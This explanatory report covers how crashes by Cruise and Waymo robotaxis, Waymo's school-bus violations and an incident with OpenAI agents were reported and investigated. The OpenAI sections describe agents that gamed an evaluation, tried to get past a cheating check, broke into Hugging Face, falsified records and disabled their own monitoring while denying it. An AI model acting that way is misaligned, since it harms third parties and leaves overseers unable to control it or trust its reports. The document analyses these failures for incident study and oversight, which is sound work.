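Nobody outside a company can review an event they haven't heard about, or investigate it properly without evidence. The Cruise case shows what has to work:

- Something must trigger a report. In San Francisco the injury did.
- The company needs a deadline. NHTSA then required a report within one day and an update on the tenth.
- It must give a written account. Nobody could establish afterwards what the DMV saw on the video call, but the text of the one-day report was beyond dispute, and the federal penalties rested on the written reports.
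- It must preserve its logs. Cruise kept the car's recording, but its incident database could not show which employees had looked at the photographs from the scene.
- The regulator needs the power to demand more. The CPUC asked for information and video on 5 October and allowed 14 days, all of which Cruise used. The DMV could stop the cars altogether.

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA says the order covers crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, so a system switching off just before impact doesn't exempt the company from reporting. The crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, required a vehicle to be towed, or caused enough property damage.

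NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. According to a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register, companies must now report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly. They no longer have to file updates at fixed intervals if they have nothing new. The threshold for property damage is $1,000, as FleetOwner reports in *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The following invented cases show where the limits fall, assuming that nothing else happened that would require a report:

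| What a driverless car does | Report required? |
|---|---|
| Knocks over a cyclist, who rides away unhurt | yes |
| Does $3,000 of damage to a parked car | yes, monthly |
| Does $600 of damage to a parked car | no |
| Stops just short of a child | no |
| Enters a closed construction site and hits nothing | no |

The threshold spares NHTSA many trivial reports, but the last two cases could be more informative than a dented bumper. Airlines look for such near misses in their flight data, but a regulator that relies on crash reports has to learn of them some other way. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two of which had come to light only through social media.

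A longer deadline would not have helped with Cruise, because its leaders knew about the dragging before the company filed its first report. The scheduled update did not help either, because the paralegal asked colleagues for news, misunderstood a reply about the woman's condition and filed the old account again. In other cases, longer deadlines might produce fuller reports, since engineers need time to read a log.

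NHTSA has also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. This prevents duplicates like those IIHS had to remove by hand. It may also remove a useful check, because a company can't always know whether another company's information differs from its own.

European rules put more emphasis on the recorder. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane automatically while a driver remains available to take over. Each car must record when certain events happen, such as the system being switched on or off, an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision. Manufacturers must also report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car. For fully automated vehicles, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 likewise requires both recorded data and reports on vehicles in service. A recorder that stored only events of this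 kind could have shown that Cruise's car detected a collision and then began another manoeuvre. That would have given an investigator a reason to ask for the video, but would not have revealed that a woman was under the car.

### The collision in Santa Monica

Reporting was much faster after a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a 9-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026), five days after the crash, whereas it took two weeks to open one after the Cruise crash.

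According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her, then stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, whereas Cruise's car had pulled over by itself before anyone checked where the pedestrian was.

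Prompt reporting does not show that the car drove well. The speed limit where it hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A car going 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so the log should show whether this car was already above 15 mph inside the slower zone. NHTSA is examining the car's speed, its caution around a school at drop-off time and its response after the impact. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause in its March account.

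The NTSB also had video from a school security camera. NHTSA initially said the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB described a line of cars waiting at a stop sign. Investigators can use footage from a camera outside Waymo's control to check such details without relying entirely on the company.

### Who holds the log and who chooses the extract

Cruise controlled the best evidence from the first night. Police let the company take the car back to its own premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video, which left out the dragging. The car held the full recording, which neither side had seen yet.

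Cruise also chose which footage to extract. On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer video from only six, leaving out the low front cameras that most clearly showed the impact and the second movement. Cruise employees recalled a DMV official objecting that this was not the video the department had seen before, and asking for the nine-camera view. That suggests the DMV had seen at least part of the full video on 3 October, which supports Cruise's account, but it does not show that the video had played to the end.

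Cruise's security analysts searched the presenter's computer and confirmed that he had the full video at the time of the call, but they could not tell whether he had played all of it. If Cruise had sent the DMV the file beforehand, the search would have been unnecessary.

The inquiries Cruise paid for had similar limits. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. The public version of Exponent's report omits much of the detail about how the software tracked the woman and judged the collision. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar, points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise. He notes that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

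Outsiders can still test some of the conclusions, because Exponent published its timings. It calculated that the car could have avoided the woman if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the impact, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react to that collision and start braking. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Given Exponent's own figures, that conclusion is hard to accept for a computer. It is more plausible for a human driver, because Exponent put typical reactions to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds.

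A regulator could depend less on the company by taking an unedited copy of the log soon after a crash, before anyone chooses an extract. It would still need outside evidence to notice anything missing from that copy. In San Francisco, such evidence was already online the next morning. A Cruise engineer told colleagues that people could work out that the car had dragged the pedestrian by comparing a bystander's video of where it ended up with footage from before the impact.

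## The outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigators had to deal with about 1,200 agents, many of which had run for days, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, whereas the inquiries into the Cruise crash had to explain what one car did in about twelve seconds.

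In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, a model must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some of these agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal service. The attack grew out of this joint attempt to cheat.

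### Three investigators and six days

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside organisations to analyse what happened: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work on OpenAI's premises. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

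The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI then invited them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later about 285 | OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion |
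| 5–6 August | the same 285 | a check showed that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | nearly complete; investigators discovered that agents had falsified some records |

The investigators drew messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that roughly 30 per cent could be traced. A report written after the first visit would therefore have missed more than two-thirds of the relevant activity, as well as the falsified records.

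OpenAI then supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the main week that matched a simple text search for the message board. This time the investigators sampled 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, identified the likely source of six more, and couldn't trace one. METR concludes that the agents in its collection produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4.7 per cent, so the sample supports "over 95%" but not much more. The check also can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere, although METR's searches suggested that little of the communication happened off the board.

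### How METR counted the agents

The figure of 1,200 comes from the text search, which anyone with the transcripts could repeat. The figure of about 700 agents taking part in the attack depends on judgement. A language model read every transcript and marked agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something that clearly served the attack, such as looking for a way in. Some may have taken part only briefly, and not all of the 700 got inside Hugging Face's systems. The classification also contains errors, and their extent is unknown. In a similar search for agents that had tampered with their records, METR later noticed cases that the model had missed.

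Both figures are small beside the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. Which agents joined in was far from random, however. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

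(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task may just be very hard, but the ratio is good evidence that tasks with no achievable solution led the agents to the board.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

For METR, an agent's motive is a purpose that appears in its written reasoning. Language models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and listed every purpose they found. These were the most important:

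| Purpose | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the task, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the models had to choose one main purpose for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and says the two purposes were often hard to tell apart.

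OpenAI describes the motive differently, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR's explanation, that they wanted to learn how to get past a check for cheating, is more convincing for the agents it sampled. Many were already confident that their task was impossible and that there was no proper solution to steal. They had also worked out the hidden data that would count as proof, but they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer they already had.

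OpenAI's description may fit the start of the attack better. The agent that first asked for access to Hugging Face did so to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. An hour when hundreds of agents were joining an operation already under way is poor evidence of why it began.

The difference matters for prevention because keeping solutions out of reach would do little to stop an agent trying to learn how its work is scored. Removing the impossible tasks would address both motives.

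### Written reasoning as evidence

Investigators of the Tempe crash could read the labels that Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg, but the log contained no explanation of why the labels kept changing. An agent's transcript, by contrast, usually includes a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before it acts. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Sentences like this are strong evidence against the idea that the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise. METR looked for agents that believed this and found none, though it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question.

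The evidence is better still when an agent's reasoning, messages and actions agree, because an investigator can check each step against a separate record. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board, where another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into helping). The first agent noted the veto and apparently dropped the idea. METR also searched for agents that considered warning a human about what was going on and found between three and six, but none of them gave a warning.

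But a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A reviewer who counted only the shortcuts that appeared in the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

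OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which makes the reasoning in METR's transcripts more credible than that of Google's model after the penalty. The agents also showed no sign of writing misleading reasoning to fool the scoring program, although many were keen to falsify the rest of the record. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent had planted the result shown for at least one command. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

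OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Yet the transcripts with planted results came from OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI had not noticed these cases, but neither report settles this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their remit.

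The best way to test a stated motive is the counterfactual method that Volvo used after the Tempe crash. An experimenter could tell new agents that nobody will read their transcripts, keep everything else the same, and see whether they still try to break in. METR could not do this with the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators with only the written record.

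The investigators also could not read much of the record themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to search and summarise the transcripts. Copies of the same model had made up 5 per cent of the agents. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. Another analysis missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They also could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately.

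METR is therefore less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Its count of agents on the message board is reliable, and it has good evidence that many of them knew they were going beyond their task. Its breakdown of their motives is a reasonable first estimate.

### OpenAI's account and the questions METR could not ask

OpenAI gives a longer history, which starts before the period METR examined:

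- 26 May: at about this time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run with its own message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- 5 July: after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.
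- 11–13 July: agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- 19 July: another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its agents.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence linking them to Hugging Face.

OpenAI discovered its agents' role a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board. The monitoring had alerted people to the problem on 27 June, but they let the run continue.

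To explain the crash in Tempe, the NTSB examined the software, then the operator, Uber's management and the state of Arizona. METR's inquiry was narrower because its agreement with OpenAI covered only seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI examined some of these matters itself, with advice from outside specialists including the security firm CrowdStrike.

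It candidly reports that in the training runs it reviewed, models had earned rewards for cheating, and forbidden probing of their surroundings became more common as training went on. OpenAI also ran an automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the incident. It reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe data, this tested the remedy on a case the engineers already knew.

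OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by the conclusions. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the two reports, points out that OpenAI's own report contains almost no verbatim reasoning.

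A reader commenting below the online version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, asks for the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, required by law if companies won't grant it. METR had made a milder proposal in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. By its last visit, METR had far more transcripts than the 80 or so it started with, though fewer than it had asked for. Custody of the evidence was less of a problem than after the Cruise crash. The narrow list of questions was a greater limitation because it kept METR from examining the decision of 27 June.

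### Nineteen cases and a late call to Australia

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that one of these agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

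The most controversial case involved an Australian government portal with data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Bouke, the event occurred on 18 June, OpenAI detected it 54 days later, on 11 August, and it was disclosed on 24 September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September, at least three weeks after OpenAI detected it. By comparison, American robotaxi companies have five days to report their most severe crashes.

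Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". People dispute how serious it was, and Bouke cites a news report of growing doubts that the agent hacked the portal. The delay made these doubts harder to settle because the Australians lost the chance to examine their own systems while the evidence was fresh.

### What the public records leave out

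Nineteen published cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs it searched or how thoroughly. Bouke asked what a record must contain for someone to estimate the hazard, meaning the chance on each attempt that an agent acts outside its permitted scope. He surveyed 22 public incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026.

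In his model, each attempt ends in one of four ways. The agent completes the task properly, stops safely, escapes its scope, or carries on to another attempt. Let e be the chance of an escape on each attempt and g the chance of a safe stop. If the task is impossible, no monitor intervenes and these chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

e / (e + g) × [1 − (1 − e − g)^K]

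With an escape chance of 1 per cent per attempt, the results are:

| Chance of a safe stop per attempt | Escape within 20 attempts | Escape within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 63% |
| 4% | 13% | 20% |

Over a long run, the agent that sometimes gives up is about a third as likely to escape as the other agent, although both have the same chance of escaping on each attempt. An evaluation that doesn't record safe stops can't distinguish between them.

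The chance of an escape is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, a model tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Counting only successes would give a rate of 12 per cent and leave out that the model tried in nearly every run. Most of those attempts could have become incidents if the barriers had been weaker.

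Few of the 102 evaluations record what the calculation needs:

| Recorded in the evaluation | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Actions outside the permitted scope, or violations of the task's rules | 87 |
| Safe stopping, as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Blocked attempts, separately from successful ones | 23 (12 only partly) |
| Running out of attempts, separately from failing | 20 (10 only partly) |
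| Step-by-step records, released to the public | 26 (6 only partly) |
| Everything needed for the full estimate | 0 |

The incident reports are less detailed. Nine of the 22 do not make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and five do not record whether it stopped. Companies write these reports after something has gone wrong, so the reports describe the attempt that succeeded and rarely the earlier ones. An open route to the internet contributed to 19 of the 22 incidents.

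These counts involve some judgement. When a second reader classified the incidents, the two readers agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55 per cent of cases, mostly because one saw an answer in the report where the other saw none. But Bouke's main conclusion holds even if every doubtful answer counts in the evaluations' favour.

His proposed reporting standard and METR's difficulties together suggest what a log of an AI agent should contain:

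- Every forbidden attempt, including those that the system blocked.
- Every attempt to stop. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and it then tried to give up seven more times. A log without those attempts would make it look relentless.
- The exact time of each action. METR had to estimate times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Its typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst in its tests was about nine hours.
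- The command that actually ran, recorded somewhere the agent can't alter, alongside the command that the agent requested.
- Activity from before a restart. Restarts had erased parts of many of METR's transcripts.
- Messages between agents, with a reliable record of which agent sent each one.
- The written reasoning, from a model whose developer has not trained it to make that reasoning look good.

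A company should also keep a secured copy of the model for experiments. Bouke wants incident reports to give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure, which would make delays like the one in Australia visible.

### METR's review of a claim about safety

In October 2026, METR published a review of a claim by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. With no break-in to reconstruct, METR had to judge whether the evidence supported a claim about harm that had not happened.

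METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

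The July inquiry could establish from one well-documented case that agents had behaved badly, but no number of harmless transcripts could establish with the same certainty that a model won't, particularly if it might behave differently when it has more to gain. METR's agreement also depends on when METR is asked. If the risk seems low mainly because a model's capabilities are limited, a more capable model needs a new review, even if Anthropic trains and monitors it in the same way.

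## Waymo's school-bus violations before and after the fix

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released new software for its driverless taxis, and some of them began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo's checks before the release had missed the fault, but its routine monitoring detected it within weeks. Waymo had installed a fix in every affected taxi by 17 November, but the violations continued, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix was adequate. An NTSB inquiry into a later incident pointed to a different cause.

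An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off. Every state requires cars to stop for it, in both directions on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). None of the known incidents injured anyone.

### Two features that came into conflict

Waymo described the fault to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its taxis already had a feature that moves them when the software classifies them as blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the taxi drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

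In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman points out that the taxi had no reason to move, because the bus would stay stopped until its driver had closed the door and turned off the signals. Koopman has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years and is one of Waymo's sharpest critics.

The flaw was probably in the software before August. The software could already rank clearing the way above waiting for children, but the old predictions did not bring the two into conflict. Testing the predictions and the older feature separately would therefore have missed the flaw. Engineers would have measured how often the predictions were right and checked that a taxi gets out of the way of a bus that is trying to leave, and the software could have passed both tests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) says that aerospace auditors follow the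 principle of testing for system-level faults at the level of the whole system. It also cites an estimate that 57 per cent of the measures used to assess responsible AI apply to the model, and only 3 per cent to the full system.

Several tests of the whole system could have exposed the conflict:

- Replay old encounters. Engineers run recordings of past school-bus stops through the new software and flag every one in which the taxi tries to move while the stop arm is out. Replays become unreliable once the simulated car does something the real one didn't, because the recorded traffic can't react. Here, though, the first unexpected movement is the fault.
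- Inject the prediction. Engineers force the software to predict that the bus wants to leave while its arm is out, and see whether the taxi stays put. This works without the new prediction software, so it could have found the flaw before August.
- Check one fixed rule everywhere. The simulator reports any run in which a taxi sets off beside an extended stop arm, whatever the run was meant to test. Wu's invariants work in the same way.
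- List the features that can give opposite orders. Twenty features make 190 pairs, but only some of those pairs can tell a car to go and to stay at the same time.

Waymo did not describe its pre-release tests in the recall report, so it may have run some of them in a form that missed the problem. The timing may also have made the problem harder to find, because Waymo probably did most of the test driving for the software released on 20 August during the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road.

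### From the first event to the recall

| Date | Event | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September | design review, which missed the fault |
| 22 September | a taxi slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on too early, the first known event | routine review |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such events and identify the fault | routine review |
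| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports | event-triggered review |
| 30 October | a Waymo safety committee decides to install a fix outside the normal release schedule | |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages, after validating it | design review of the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | |
| 12 January 2026 | a taxi passes a bus in Austin, Texas, after a remote worker's wrong answer | event-triggered review by the NTSB |
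| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles and announces it three days later | remedy check |

NHTSA started from a single incident in Atlanta, which also happened on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a taxi that stopped beside a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to children getting off. Waymo's monitoring probably found a different event, since the taxi in that one only slowed down. NHTSA reasoned that other incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

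Waymo says its engineers made the discovery in October but doesn't give the day, so outsiders can't tell whether it came before or after NHTSA intervened. Koopman believes Waymo reacted only to public pressure. The recall report supports a more favorable reading, in which a rising rate in Waymo's own data prompted the analysis. Even on that reading, about six weeks passed between the software's wide release and the decision to fix it.

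The recall did not change how the taxis drove, because every taxi already had the fix. Waymo's internal Safety Board decided on 2 December to file it. Eight days earlier, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, had asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it planned to file a recall.

### Why the counts differ

Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin Independent School District counted 19 incidents in its 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025).

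Both figures can be right, because the district counted every illegal pass its cameras recorded, while Waymo counted only citations it attributed to this fault. So at least seven of the district's 19 violations were not among Waymo's 12. Some of the seven may have happened before the fault was introduced. The district's count starts on 19 August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, but most taxis did not get the faulty software until mid-September. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so taxis were apparently passing buses illegally there before the release too.

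Other incidents don't match Waymo's description of taxis that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off too early. Reporters from the Austin station KXAN watched the videos for NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Some taxis did not stop for the bus, and others drove past its first stop arm before stopping abruptly beside it. Koopman makes the same objection to the recall. The fix may have addressed some of these cases too, because it included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not specify.

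The district complained that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. That assurance was premature, because installation began that day and took until 17 November. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so the taxis involved may still have had the old software. To tell whether the fix failed, an investigator would need to know which version each taxi was running at the time.

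### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin came to a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The taxi passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

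The taxi stopped before any other vehicle did. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed the bus. The taxi sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the worker answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while its arms were still out, and the car behind the taxi followed.

The November fix could not have prevented this. It stopped taxis from giving keeping the road clear for the bus priority over waiting for it, but this taxi had stopped correctly and drove on because of the answer it received. In the supply-truck example, the recalled fault corresponds to a bad decision rule, and this one to the closed filling station that a clerk had left on the list. A reviewer who saw only the taxi's question, the answer and the resulting action would find the decision sound.

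Waymo's remote workers advise its taxis but do not drive them. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about 70 were on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, or about one for every 43. The NTSB's March account did not explain why the worker answered wrongly. The worker may have had a poor view of the bus or taken the passing cars as a sign that its signals were off. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation, because the bus's signals were on throughout and Waymo (2026) puts the typical one-way delay from its American centres at 150 milliseconds.

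Engineers can validate a remote worker's answer by the same steps as a sensor reading. They list the possible answers, including a late one and none at all. They then inject a fault by answering "No" about a bus with its arms out, and check whether the taxi stays stopped. They can also compare the answer with the taxi's camera data, although the taxi presumably requested help because its software had low confidence. In that case, a second worker could provide an independent opinion. Because a taxi that waits unnecessarily delays traffic for a minute or two, while one that leaves too early may hit a child, a single "No" should not be enough to send it past a bus.

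Seven companies told US Senator Edward Markey that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. His office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. That conclusion is fair for Waymo, at least for advice about school buses in January 2026.

### What the bus cameras added

Regulators depended on Cruise for the best video of its crash, but the Austin school district had its own video from cameras on all 519 of its buses. The cameras send footage of apparent violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard the doubtful ones. The district's police review the rest and mail citations to the cars' owners.

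The bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. The district looked for Waymo's taxis in the footage only after the Atlanta incident, as Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Within weeks it had found enough incidents to show that the Atlanta one was not isolated, and it later found that violations were continuing after the fix. In one video, from 1 December, the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the taxi passed, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

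Pickford also argues that Waymo must have known about the violations, because it paid each ticket on time (The Texas Tribune, 2026). But the district's lawyer had asked for $2,100 in outstanding fines in October. A payment also shows only that somebody in the company handled the ticket, and engineers can learn from it only if that person passes it on.

Bus cameras show what a taxi did but not why, so the NTSB needed the exchange with the remote worker to explain the January incident. The cameras also record violations only in districts that have them. Los Angeles schools told Blad that they had no documented incidents, but that is weak evidence of good driving unless somebody was watching the buses there as closely as in Austin.

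### Whether the fix worked in Austin

By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets. According to the published dates, 19 were from 14 November or earlier, four were from December and two were from January. The number of school weeks in the next table is approximate.

| Period | School weeks | Violations | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
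| 17 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 15 January to 9 March 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the fix had made no difference, the second period would have had about nine violations. Six or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five, so these figures can't show that the November fix helped. The third period had no violations in seven weeks. Even at an average rate of one a week, that would happen less than once in 1,000 times. Something apparently improved after mid-January, unless the district was slow to issue tickets. Public records don't show whether Waymo changed the software, the instructions to remote workers or the streets its taxis used.

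Waymo had tried to improve its performance before then. In early December the district lent it a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two taxis there for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, as saying that two or three more violations followed. Such a test is useful for learning how the taxi's sensors register different buses' lights, but a car park has no oncoming traffic, and the test may not have involved remote workers.

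### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, on 6 November 2026. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. It will assess the fix and investigate what caused the later incidents, Reuters reports in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA could then press for a new or wider recall, but it has not yet found that the fix failed.

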